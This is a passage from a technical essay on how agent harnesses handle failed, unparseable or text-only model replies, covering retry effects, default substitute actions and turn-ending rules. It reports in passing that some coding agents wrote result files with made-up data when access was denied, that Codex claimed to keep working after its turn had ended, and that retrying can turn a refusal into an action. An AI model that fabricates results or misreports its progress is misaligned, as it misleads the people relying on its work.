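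Real retries are often much less effective, partly because some steps are harder than others. Suppose nine steps in ten never fail and the tenth always fails, perhaps because its arguments don't fit within the token limit. The average failure rate is again 10%, but retries don't lower it. In general, if *e* varies from step to step, the average of *e*^(*k* + 1) is at least as large as the average *e* raised to that power. Using the average failure rate in the formula therefore tends to underestimate how many steps still fail after retries, even when the attempts at each step are independent.

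The formula also doesn't hold when decoding is deterministic. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same request produces the same reply unless small numerical differences between runs change it. If the first attempt fails, every identical retry fails too, and the probability of failure stays at *e* however large *k* is.

A polluted history can make later attempts worse than the first. Zhanfu Yang's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an attempt as a sequence of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ after a failed attempt. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* in a clean context and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* in a contaminated one. It follows that

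*P*(all fail) = (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^*k*

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, quotes Yang's estimate from a benchmark of software tasks that the error rate after a failure in the context (ε₁) was 7.1 times the rate in a clean context (ε₀). If a call fails 5% of the time in a clean context and the harness retries it twice, three independent attempts would all fail about once in 8,000 cases. With Yang's ratio, each retry would fail about 36% of the time, and all three attempts would fail about once in 160 cases. The ratio comes from whole coding tasks and may not apply to formatting errors, but failures left in the context could plausibly make further errors more likely in any harness.

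### Why a model repeats a failed call

Gumaan set out to find which part of the failure record causes the harm. The study compared the probability of a failed call *a* before and after the harness added the call and its error message *o* to the context *C*:

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C* with *a* and *o* added)

Here π is the probability that the model writes the call. If *G* is positive, the failure record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as designers intend. *G* was negative for all six models in the study, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. Under greedy decoding, the models wrote an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, although two of the six never did.

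Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text. Neither shortening the error message nor adding a hint about the correct argument had a measurable effect on repetition. Quoting the bad call in the error message, which might seem helpful, made repetition slightly worse.

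The second part of the study ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 500 million parameters, on 24 office tasks under six versions of the harness. The model used greedy decoding and had at most six steps per task.

| Harness version | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: failed call and error stay in the history | 42% | 31% | 29% |
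| Standard, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed call replaced by a short description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard, with failed calls blocked during decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt gave by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the request that led to the failure, and with greedy decoding the model then writes the same call again. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but that the failed call itself should not be what is added. Deletion would probably cause less repetition in a harness that samples with some randomness, but the study did not test this.

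Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks, because the model could change a call without fixing it. In one run, it tried to save a converted distance with `content=str(54.6806)`, and the harness rejected the argument. Under the standard harness, the model sent the identical call five times. When the harness blocked that exact text, the model added pieces of the error message as an extra argument but never fixed the bad one.

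The harness that told the model not to repeat failed calls had the highest success rate, 17 percentage points above the standard harness. The reason is unclear, because the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the gain. The table covers only one tiny model and 24 tasks, so it is much better evidence about repetition than about which harness is best.

Larger models may also get stuck, but they seem to vary their attempts, so exact repetition may be less common among them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, with random sampling and deliberately broken tools. After a fault, the agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, but they rarely repeated a call with identical arguments.

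### Where to put the error message

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied larger open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their question was whether the place of an error message in the conversation affects recovery. They compared five forms:

| Form | Failed call and its error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool's error |
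| C2 | Removed | A note with guidance, usually at the end of the earlier user message |
| C3 | Kept | The same note in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | The same note in a new user message |

The note named the failed call, its arguments and the error. The guidance was one sentence telling the model to repeat the call, correct it or stop, depending on the error. C2 and C4 therefore removed the failed exchange but kept its content, unlike the deletion that did badly in Gumaan's test.

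The errors came from tools rather than from parsing. Some were close to invalid actions, such as an edit with an empty search string, while others were temporary outages, where repeating the call was the right response. With ordinary error messages, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into a note made these five act correctly almost every time. Repeating an unparseable call would be a mistake, since a parser that rejects a text once will reject it again.

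Removing the failed exchange could keep Llama models from stopping when they should. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, 2% with C2, and 100% with C3. The instruction "Do not call any tool again." didn't help a smaller Llama model stop, but adding a new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

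Across all models, C3 led to the correct next action slightly more often than C2 in artificial scenarios, by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones. Without the Llama models, the difference was close to zero. C3 and C4 performed similarly, which suggests that the new message matters more than whether the failed exchange stays in the history. In histories from real coding sessions, C3 beat the ordinary error message by 34.4 percentage points in each of two single-model tests.

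Woo and colleagues also built C3 into the software that runs the model and tested it on complete tasks. In ToolMaze, a benchmark where tools fail by design, C3 raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. In a small test where a data service refused access to a coding agent, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with C3. Without C3, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and in the other runs it wrote a result file with made-up data.

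The software inferred the type of error from its wording and gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the visible errors in ToolMaze. A version that was given the type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance inside the tool's error, which is the weaker position. This is encouraging for harnesses that handle unusable outputs, because a harness that fails to parse a call can identify exactly which check failed and give accurate guidance.

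Gumaan's results favor keeping the faulty text out of the next request, while Woo and colleagues found that a note containing the failed call and its arguments worked well in larger models. I wouldn't adopt one fixed retry format based on either study. Both used open models with greedy decoding, so builders with a different setup need to measure recovery in their own.

### Retrying changes which actions get through

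A successful retry gives the harness a real action from the model, but it may not be representative of what the model does. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the model attempts action *a*, and let *r*(*a*) be the probability that it writes that action in a readable form. If the harness keeps sending the same request until a reply parses, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it ends up with *a* is

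*P*(*a* | parsed) = *P*(*a*) *r*(*a*) / Σ*ᵦ* *P*(*b*) *r*(*b*)

where *b* runs over all the actions the model might attempt. Retrying leaves the proportions unchanged only if all these actions are equally easy to write.

If the log-file agent also had a tool for writing reports, the model might begin half of the time by deleting a file and half of the time by writing a long report on its planned deletions. The short deletion call might parse 98% of the time, but the report might contain so many quotation marks that its call parses only 50% of the time. After retries, deletions would make up 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.25), or about 66%, of the first actions. Someone who studied the log would conclude that the agent is hastier than it is. A retry limit would leave this bias in the steps that succeed and increase the number of steps that end with no action.

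In the extreme case, the reply can never parse, such as a refusal in a harness that accepts only tool calls. Asking the model again can then turn the refusal into an action.

Differences in parsing can also distort a comparison between harnesses. Gumaan had to discard one full set of runs because the example in the prompt was laid out as a dialogue, and the models copied the label "you:" into their replies. The parser rejected these replies at a rate that differed between the harness versions. Gumaan then changed the example and made the parser strip such labels. This simple repair made the experiment fairer, because the label could be interpreted in only one way and was unrelated to the model's choice of action.

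If a retry includes an error message, the formula no longer applies, since the later replies answer a different request. The accepted action may partly reflect the wording of the error. If the log keeps only the last attempt, a reader can't tell whether the action was the model's first choice or was influenced by the error message.

### Retry limits that multiply

Several programs may retry the same failure without coordinating. A client library can resend a failed request, the harness can repeat the step, and a program above the harness can restart the whole task. If these layers allow up to *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ attempts, the total can reach *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *n*₃. For example, if a library made three attempts at each of Narrative's 11 inference jobs, one answer could take 33 requests.

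Joshi found this in his own harness, Crewroom, when he simulated a provider that answered every request with an overload error. The part that sends requests made three attempts in each of the agent loop's six rounds, with waits between rounds, for a total of 18 requests. The counter restarted each round, so the user never saw a count higher than "try 2 of 10". The log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts". The harness also gave up about five minutes before the stop time it had displayed.

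An overloaded provider is a different problem from a malformed action, but retries multiply the same way in both cases. Joshi proposes treating everything from the first failure until an answer arrives as one episode, with a single limit on its total time and number of attempts. He also wants only one layer to retry any given failure, which Crewroom did not yet achieve. Crewroom's cap on the number of waiting rounds kept its retries from going on much longer.

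## Substituting an action: doing nothing, repeating the last one, or using a fixed choice

Some environments need an action even after every retry has failed. A game moves on to its next turn, a motor has to receive some value, and a two-player round can't end until both players have chosen. The harness then has to supply an action itself. It can do nothing, repeat the last action, use a fixed action, pick a legal action at random, or apply a hand-written rule.

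These substitutions differ in how much of the state *s* the default *d*(*y*, *s*) uses. A fixed action uses none of it. Repetition needs only the last action, a random legal action needs the list of actions the environment currently allows, and a hand-written rule can use all the information available to the harness.

The harness also has to decide what to tell the model about the substitution. In the next request, it can name the replacement, mention only that the reply failed, show the new observation without comment, or present the replacement as the model's own choice, which gives the model a false history.

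### Doing nothing

Game environments often include a no-op, an action that does nothing. MineRL is a package of Minecraft environments for training agents, and its guide, *General Information*, lists a no-op and a random action for every environment. An action there consists mostly of on/off settings for keys such as "attack" and "back", and a no-op leaves them off.

Whether this is harmless depends on what the environment does in the meantime. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the harness executes action *a* in state *s*. A no-op *n* leaves the environment alone only if

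*T*(*s*, *n*) = *s*

The log folder satisfies this condition as long as no other program changes it, but Minecraft usually doesn't. A player breaks a block by holding down the attack key, so a no-op halfway through loses the progress on that block. Nearby monsters also keep moving during the no-op.

A no-op can also waste a step when the environment doesn't change on its own. If the harness adds no message, the next request may contain the same information as the one that failed, so the no-op amounts to a retry that uses up a step. Under greedy decoding, the model could then repeat the same failure until the agent reaches its step limit. Adding a short note about the failure at least changes the request.

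Some environments have no neutral action. A poker player who doesn't respond to a bet has to fold and loses the chips they have already put in the pot. In a game with only two moves, the harness has to turn a missing reply into one of them.

### Repeating the last action

Repeating the last action works well for actions that set a value and badly for actions that adjust the current value. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice has the same effect as setting it once, but raising it by two degrees twice raises it by four. A second click on a checkbox undoes the first. In Minecraft, repeating "attack" may finish breaking a block that would stay unbroken after a no-op, while repeating "forward" may walk the player off a cliff.

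The model's next input is the result of the repeated action, which can be misleading. Suppose the log-file agent deletes the first old file and then returns an empty reply. The harness repeats the deletion, and the operating system reports that the file does not exist. Unless the harness reports that it repeated the deletion, the model may respond as if its original deletion had failed or it had used the wrong path.

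A harness that repeats the last action also needs a default for the first step, because if the model's first reply is unusable, there is no previous action to repeat.

Researchers sometimes repeat actions on purpose. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, includes a wrapper called StickyAction that randomly replaces an agent's action with the previous one (*Action Wrappers*). A builder could use it to measure how well an agent copes when its previous action is repeated at a known rate.

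### Zero or hold

Control engineers had to choose between these two defaults long before language models existed. In a networked control system, a controller computes a command and sends it over a link to an actuator, such as a motor or a valve. If the link drops the message, the actuator still has to do something. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest rules. Let *c*ₖ be the command that the controller computes at step *k* and *u*ₖ the command that the actuator applies. Let *g*ₖ be 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it does not. The rules are

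zero: *u*ₖ = *g*ₖ*c*ₖ

hold: *u*ₖ = *g*ₖ*c*ₖ + (1 − *g*ₖ)*u*ₖ₋₁

Zeroing corresponds to a no-op, and holding corresponds to hold-last. An example shows why neither is always better. Let *x* be the distance from a target, and let each command *u* change it to *x*′ = *x* + *u*. The system starts at *x* = 10, and the controller plans the commands −5, −5 and 0.

| What happens | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
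|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command arrives | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second command lost, zero | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second command lost, hold | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third command lost, zero | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third command lost, hold | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

In this system, one lost command causes an error of |*c*ₖ| under the zero rule and |*c*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁| under the hold rule, so holding is better if the missing command was closer to the previous command than to zero. The actuator can't check this without the missing command.

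The example also assumes that the controller sends its plan without measuring *x* again. A controller that does measure it, like an agent that receives a new observation, can correct an error at the next step. A single lost command then does fairly little harm, but a series of losses can do much more. If the link fails just before the third command and stays down for ten steps, the zero rule leaves *x* at its target, while the hold rule takes it to −50.

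Zeroing has its own problem if the system drifts. Suppose that *x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*, so the distance grows by 20% at every step without a command. Two no-ops in a row take the system from 5 to 7.2. More generally, let the growth factor be *a* and suppose that each command goes missing independently with probability ν. At best, a command that arrives brings *x* to zero, while a missing one leaves *ax*. The expected square of the distance is then ν*a*² times its previous value, and it shrinks only if

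ν < 1/*a*²

This agrees with Schenato's threshold for a one-variable system under the zero rule. With *a* = 1.2, the system can tolerate losing up to about 69% of commands, but with *a* = 2 the limit is 25%. The harm a no-op does therefore depends heavily on how fast the environment gets worse by itself.

Schenato judged each rule by the expected total of two penalties, one for distance from the target and one for the size of the commands that reach the system. Even with a single variable, the better rule depended on the loss probability and on how the penalties were weighted. Intuitively, holding makes sense early on, when the next command is likely to resemble the last one, and zeroing makes sense once the system has settled and the right command is close to zero. Schenato suggests that earlier researchers preferred zeroing mainly because it gives simpler equations.

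Later work has not found one rule better in every case. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2020) describes holding as much better in most cases, especially while a system is still approaching its target, though harder to compute. *Stabilization of infinite-dimensional systems under quantization and packet loss* (2024) simulates a system in which a sensor sends rounded readings, some of which are lost. Both rules brought the system to its target, but rounding errors during the losses were larger under holding.

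Schenato also calculated a separate optimal controller for each rule, so each controller took the default into account. Language models aren't tuned this way, although a prompt can explain what happens when a reply is unusable. The formulas don't carry over directly, because no action lies halfway between `list_files` and `delete_file`. But it still matters whether the next correct action is more likely to be the same as the last one or to be nothing.

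Schenato mentions a third option that avoids this guess. The controller sends several planned future commands in each message, and the actuator stores them. If a later message is lost, the actuator applies the command planned for that step in the last message it received. In the example above, the first message would contain −5, −5 and 0, so losing either of the next two messages would do no damage. This needs more computation and larger messages. An agent harness could do something similar by asking the model for its next few actions and storing the extras. The substituted action would come from the model, though the model would have chosen it before seeing the latest observation.

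### A fixed action in BALROG

A fixed action is the easiest default to write, and its effects depend on where the agent is. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of six game environments, ranging from simple grid-world errands to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. When a model returns an invalid action, BALROG notifies the model, executes a default action, such as doing nothing or a standard move like "north", and logs the event.

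The model therefore receives feedback that its action was invalid, but Paglieri and colleagues mention no message that names the replacement. A model might have to infer from the next observation that it has moved north. BALROG also presents past actions to the model as its own earlier messages. If a harness with this layout wrote "north" into the history, the move would appear to be the model's own choice. If it left the invalid action there, the history would not match what happened in the game.

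How much harm a single default action does depends on the game. A BabyAI task takes on the order of ten turns, so one wasted turn is about a tenth of the task. NetHack takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns, and a single wasted turn rarely matters unless a monster is nearby. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules of the game by pushing blocks with words on them. One unintended step could push a word out of place and break a rule that the solution needs, so doing nothing would be much safer than a standard move.

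Because the default always points the same way, a model that fails ten times in a row under a "north" default would walk ten squares north, or as far as the nearest wall. Someone watching the recording might mistake this for deliberate exploration. BALROG's log helps here by letting researchers count the invalid actions and examine the situations in which they occurred.

### Random and nearby legal actions

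Substituting a random legal action avoids favoring one direction or move. poke-env, a library for programs that play Pokémon battles, has two settings for invalid actions, described in its guide *Action Mapping and Strict/Fake Modes*. Strict mode raises an error, while the other mode substitutes a random legal order. The guide recommends strict mode while a developer is still checking that the program's actions translate correctly into the game. This is sensible because random substitution would hide translation errors.

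In a Pokémon battle, the worst result of a poor legal move is usually losing the battle, but in other environments a legal action can do permanent damage. If the log folder contains 40 files and only three are old, a random deletion has a 37 in 40 chance of removing a file the person wanted to keep. Random substitution also makes a run harder to reproduce unless the harness records the action chosen or the random seed.

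Random choices can also make a simulation's aggregate results look more human. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared networks of simulated players with people who had played the same game. In one experiment, 20% of the simulated players were designed to choose at random in every round. In the network where players had different numbers of neighbors, this raised the correlation with the human pattern of cooperation over time from 0.622 to 0.743. A harness that only occasionally substitutes a random choice may have a different effect, but the result suggests that a simulation could look more human partly because its harness was replacing the model's replies with random choices.

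A harness can also substitute a legal action close to the one the model requested. This often makes sense when the action is a quantity. Gymnasium has a wrapper that clips a numerical action to the allowed range, so a steering angle of 95 degrees could become 90. It makes less sense when the numbers are only labels. JaxARC, a library of grid-puzzle environments, replaces an invalid operation with the nearest valid one by default. If operation 12 fills a shape and operation 13 moves it, the two have adjacent numbers but different effects.

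JaxARC also has a "reject" policy, which replaces the invalid operation with −1 to mark it as rejected, and a "passthrough" policy, which leaves it unchanged. If the code doesn't recognize the policy name, it substitutes the nearest valid operation. A developer who misspelled "reject" would therefore get substitution instead, without any warning from this part of the code.

Some designers avoid substitution altogether. The game competition in *MINDGAMES* (2026), for example, has forfeit mechanisms.

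### The same missing reply in different simulations

Researchers who use language models as simulated people face the same choice and have made it in opposite ways. The clearest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player never earns less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, the fallback when retries fail is GREEN, which means cooperate, while the alternative, BROWN, means defect. The code description calls GREEN a "safe" default. The next prompt presents GREEN to the model as its own choice in the previous round, and the neighbors also see it and can respond to it. Retries sometimes failed because the server running the model was unavailable, not only because of formatting, so a technical fault could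 be recorded as cooperation.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma as part of an audit of measurements from these simulations. If their harness can't parse a reply after one retry, it substitutes DEFECT. They call this a conservative fallback, which keeps the episode in the data without adding a third action. Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), uses the same rule.

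Only DEFECT protects the player, though both descriptions make the default sound cautious. Under Ye and colleagues' payoffs, a defector earns at least 1 point per round, while a cooperator may earn nothing. In the GREEN and BROWN game, the worst payoff is zero for either choice. GREEN mainly protects the neighbors' income, since a neighbor who chose BROWN earns 10 units against GREEN and nothing against BROWN.

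One missing reply can have lasting effects when players react to each other. Suppose two players both follow Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Without failures, they cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points each under the payoffs of Ye and colleagues. Now suppose the first player's reply in round 5 is unreadable. If the harness enters COOPERATE, nothing changes. If it enters DEFECT, the second player retaliates in round 6, the first retaliates in round 7, and they take turns defecting until the end. The harness supplied only the first of these six defections, but each player cooperates in seven rounds instead of ten and earns 27 points.

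Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents who discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. An agent can write a post, repost, reply or do nothing. If it tries to repost or reply to something that is not in its feed, the harness replaces the action with a new post or with doing nothing, depending on whether the feed contains anything. These replacements also have different effects, because neighbors may see and react to a new post.

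When agents give numbers instead of choosing moves, repeating the previous value is a natural option. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Kanna and colleagues, 2026), 50 agents estimated a time of day and repeatedly adjusted their estimates after seeing their neighbors'. When an agent's requests kept failing, the harness carried forward that agent's last valid estimate and marked it as a fallback. A default of zero would have been a poor choice because it would have counted as an estimate of midnight.

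When an agent holds its last value after a failed reply, it also affects its neighbors. Suppose an agent's estimate is 16:00 and its neighbors' is 14:00. The prompt asks it to weight both equally, so it should move to 15:00. If its reply fails, it stays at 16:00, and the neighbors adjust to that value in the next turn. Hirota and colleagues left the held values out of an agent's own averages, but its neighbors had already received them. Including all the held values did not change the main classifications of the clock experiments.

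A missing answer does less damage when nothing later depends on it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about an unknown fact and asked for a probability. Every question started a new conversation, so an answer could not affect later ones. If an answer failed, the researchers filled in the prior probability (the probability before considering any of the reports) and flagged it. gpt-6-luna had 11 failures in 14,400 answers, nine of them refusals and two truncated answers. The other five models had none. Leaving out the affected cases did not change the outcome of either main test.

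The prior is a reasonable neutral answer to fill in, but it can be far from the correct one. Suppose the prior is 50% and there are six reports, each independently right 65% of the time. If the reports split evenly, the correct answer is also 50%, so the filled-in answer has no error. If all six agree, the correct answer is about 98%, so the filled-in answer is off by 48 percentage points.

| Study | What a missing or invalid reply becomes | Who responds to it |
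|---|---|---|
| *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* | GREEN, meaning cooperate | The neighbors, and the model itself in the next round |
| Ye and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | DEFECT | The opponent |
| Ye and colleagues, social network | A new post or silence | Neighbors who see the post |
| Hirota and colleagues | The agent's previous estimate | The neighbors, and the agent itself in the next turn |
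| Shao and colleagues | The prior probability | Nobody |

None of these defaults is neutral in every situation. The Prisoner's Dilemma studies show this most clearly, because the same unreadable reply would count as cooperation in one and defection in the other.

### A default computed from the current state

The strongest case for substitution comes from power restoration, where delays are harmful and the harness can test an action before using it. At each step, the agents in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* can reconnect customers, repair a line, close a switch to route power another way, or start a local generator.

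The simpler defaults would do badly here. Each episode allows only 10 or 15 actions, so doing nothing once uses up 7% to 10% of them. Repeating the last action after it succeeds would normally be illegal, because the environment doesn't let an agent reconnect customers who already have power or repair a line that already works. A fixed action would succeed at most once for the same reason.

The framework's fallback instead depends on the current state of the network, because it takes the candidate plan with the highest score. The score of a plan *p* is

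*S*(*p*) = λ₁*L*(*p*) + λ₂*N*(*p*) − λ₃*V*(*p*) − λ₄*I*(*p*)

*L* is the amount of restored demand, weighted by priority, and *N* is the number of restored critical loads, such as essential services. *V* and *I* measure violations of voltage and line limits. The network's operators can set the four weights λ.

These weights determine which plan becomes the default. Suppose plan A restores 3 units of weighted demand and one critical load, plan B restores 4.5 units and no critical load, and neither violates a limit. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, plan B scores 4.5 and plan A scores 4, so the harness chooses plan B. If the operators raise λ₂ to 2, plan A's score rises to 5 and the harness chooses it instead. The harness still chooses for the model, but it follows priorities that people have written down and can inspect.

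The harness then executes only the first action of the winning plan, and this action must pass the same test as one chosen by the model. A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and line loads that would result. If a voltage is more than 5% from its nominal value, a line exceeds its capacity, or the calculation finds no solution, the harness cancels the action and restores the network's previous state. A bad fallback can therefore waste a step, but it can't leave the simulated network outside these limits.

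After that first action, the framework replans rather than committing to the rest of the old plan. If it saved the remaining actions, it would have the kind of buffer that Schenato describes. When the next reply failed, the harness could test the next action in the old plan before turning to a score.

There is little evidence yet on how well the fallback works. The study tracked output failures on its largest test network (118 connection points) and found none in the four model roles it checked, so the fallback never ran there. The closest comparison is with a search program that tries out actions in the same simulator without a language model. Across the six test settings, this program restored 76% to 97% as much weighted demand as the full framework. It uses a different method from the fallback, so these figures only suggest that a rule with access to a good simulator can choose useful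 actions. A harness for email or payments usually has no such simulator, and it can't cancel an action after seeing what it did.

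## Replies without a tool call: finished, refused, asking or stalled

When a harness substitutes an action, it assumes that the model failed to choose one. That assumption may be wrong if the reply is readable text without a tool call, because the model may have decided not to act. Here are four replies that the log-file agent could send after listing the folder, with the likely results of the two obvious defaults:

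| Reply | If the harness ends the turn | If the harness tells the model to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Finished: "No file here is older than thirty days, so I deleted nothing." | The right outcome | The model looks for more work and may delete a newer file |
| Refused: "I won't delete these files, because an auditor may need them." | The files stay, and the person can read why | The model may delete them after all |
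| Asking: "Another program is using one of the old files. Should I delete it too?" | The person can answer | The model has to answer its own question |
| Stalled: "I'll delete the three old files now." | The files stay, though the text suggests otherwise | The model probably deletes them |

Only a stalled reply needs a nudge, a message the harness writes to make the model continue or use a tool. But a harness that checks only for tool calls can't distinguish a stalled reply from one in which the model has finished, refused or asked a question. The stop reason often doesn't help either. Providers label some refusals, but a model can also refuse in ordinary text, with the same stop reason as a normal answer.

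One reply can also fit several rows. For example, "I deleted two files. The third is still in use, so I left it. Should I remove it anyway?" contains a report of finished work, a partial refusal and a question.

Most harnesses use a fixed rule to decide when a turn ends. Either any plain-text reply ends it, or only a call to a finishing tool such as `submit` does.

### When plain text ends the turn

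Codex follows the plain-text rule, and Bolin notes that the message that ends a turn may be a follow-up question. The program then shows the message and puts the cursor in the input box. A person at the keyboard can answer a question or respond to a refusal.

This rule fails when a reply stalls, because it treats the reply as the end of the work. Chen and colleagues describe a clear case, Codex issue 10828, in which the agent wrote, "I'm continuing now..., and will return results only once complete". That response ended the turn without notice, and the agent never did the remaining work. The user had good reason to wait, because the message reads as if the agent were still working. But the model can only work while the harness is sending it requests.

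One user asked the developers to make Codex notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that they could do little except improve the model through training. The harness can't easily recognize an unexpected stop, since a successful turn also ends with a message without a tool call. But Codex could show a line such as "Turn ended, nothing is running" after every turn, so the user would know that a promise to keep working was false. Training may make such promises rarer, but the line would still help with any that remain.

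Joshi wants the harness to record one reason why each turn ended, and to explain it on screen unless the turn finished normally. This rule probably wouldn't help with issue 10828, because the harness would record the stalled reply as a normal finish and show no explanation.

A stalled reply can also be a plan. In Codex issue 5957, the harness summarized a long conversation but left out the agent's earlier edits. The agent then wrote a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. Chen and colleagues point out that the user had to check the chat history and the files to tell the stall from a completed task.

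The OpenAI Agents SDK uses a slightly stricter version of the plain-text rule. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a reply counts as the final output if it contains text of the desired type and no tool calls. If a developer has asked for structured output, such as a JSON list of deleted files, an ordinary sentence doesn't qualify.

Under this rule, a refusal could previously look like either a finished job or an agent that ran out of turns. *pypi openai-agents 0.15.0*, a copy of the release notes, explains that the SDK used to treat a refusal as empty text, so a run could complete with an empty string as its result. If the agent had to produce structured output, the SDK instead repeated the loop until it reached the turn limit.

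Since version 0.15.0, the SDK has raised a specific error for refusals, `ModelRefusalError`. Developers can add a handler that turns the error into a normal result, and for structured output the handler can return any value that fits the schema. But if the handler returned an empty list of deleted files, a refusal would look exactly like a folder with no old files.

### When only a finishing tool ends the turn

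Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), follows the finishing-tool rule by default. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a general-purpose agent that loops until the model calls `submit()`. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness adds a user message that begins, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement," followed by a request to call `submit()` if the model thinks it has completed the task.

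UK AISI gives two reasons for this design. The first is that models sometimes write that they are going to call a tool and then don't, which the guide calls "typically an oversight". They may also mention calling `submit()` without doing so. The second is that an explicit submission gives the harness a definite answer to score, so an evaluation can allow the model several attempts. Under this design, the promise in Codex issue 10828 would have triggered a nudge, and the agent might well have done the work.

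OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, provides both rules. In its SDK, a text message ends the run because the agent is supposedly waiting for the user. This is a problem in an automated pipeline, where no user will answer. OpenHands' *FAQ* therefore offers a function that sends what it calls a "fake user response":

"Please continue. Use the finish tool when done. DO NOT ask for human help."

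By default, this function starts the agent up to ten times, so a model that always replies in text has nine chances to respond to a nudge. The published code sends a tenth nudge but never runs the agent again to answer it. The example also limits each run to 100 iterations, which suggests that nudging could stretch one task to nearly 1,000. Joshi warns of a worse version, in which the code that continues the turn skips the step counter, so the turn never reaches its limit.

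The finishing-tool rule leads to the opposite error from the plain-text rule, because the harness can tell the model to continue when it should stop. A model that has finished but hasn't called the tool will often call it after that message, but it may instead take "proceed to the next step" literally and invent another step.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had a similar problem. A forum reply in *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation* confirms a bug in which the program follows a complete answer with a hidden message telling the model that its previous response was interrupted. The model then starts a new turn without any request from the user. This message is also false, so the model may try to fix or repeat an answer that was already complete.

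The finishing call can cause its own mistakes. A model may write an introductory sentence next to the call, and Joshi notes that a harness can mistake this sentence for the closing message and stop too early. If the harness asks for the closing message again, the model may reword it, so the user sees two endings. But the call also lets the harness check for unfinished background work before it accepts the ending, which Joshi says is impossible when plain text ends the turn.

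The finishing tool also suits successful work better than refusals. Inspect's default prompt describes the model as trying to "submit the best possible answer" and asks it to call the tool once it has completed the task and has an answer. A model that declines the task has neither completed it nor produced an answer. It can still submit its refusal as the answer, but this wording doesn't suggest doing so.

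Developers can change these defaults. With `submit=False`, Inspect's agent stops when the model stops calling tools. Developers can also supply a function that checks the conversation after each step and then ends the loop, continues without a message or continues with a custom message. An evaluator could use this function to prompt the model after a stalled reply and end the run after a refusal.

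### Judging each reply

Gemini CLI has a more selective mechanism called the next-speaker check, which decides whether the model or the person should go next. Weaxs (2025), in *GEMINI-CLI Settings Parameter Details*, describes its rules:

1. If the last message is a tool result, the model goes next.
2. If the model's last message is empty, the model goes next.
3. Otherwise, a second model judges whether the agent should continue. The default is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

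Because the second model reads the text, it may distinguish "Should I delete it?" from "I'll delete it now." This takes an extra request each time, and the second model can be wrong too. The rule for empty messages is cruder, because the harness continues regardless of why the message was empty, even if the model returned nothing because it was treating its work as finished.

This check is on by default in an older copy of Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* but off by default in the newer *Gemini CLI configuration*. Neither page gives a reason, so the change is not evidence that the check worked badly. Under the default settings, the same reply from the same model can lead one version of the program to continue working and another to return control to the person.

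Codex can also continue after a plain-text reply if the user sets a goal. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the `/goal` command, which OpenAI shipped on April 30, 2026. The harness stores the goal separately from the chat. When a turn ends, the harness decides whether to start another one by inserting a continuation template. According to OpenAI, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion.

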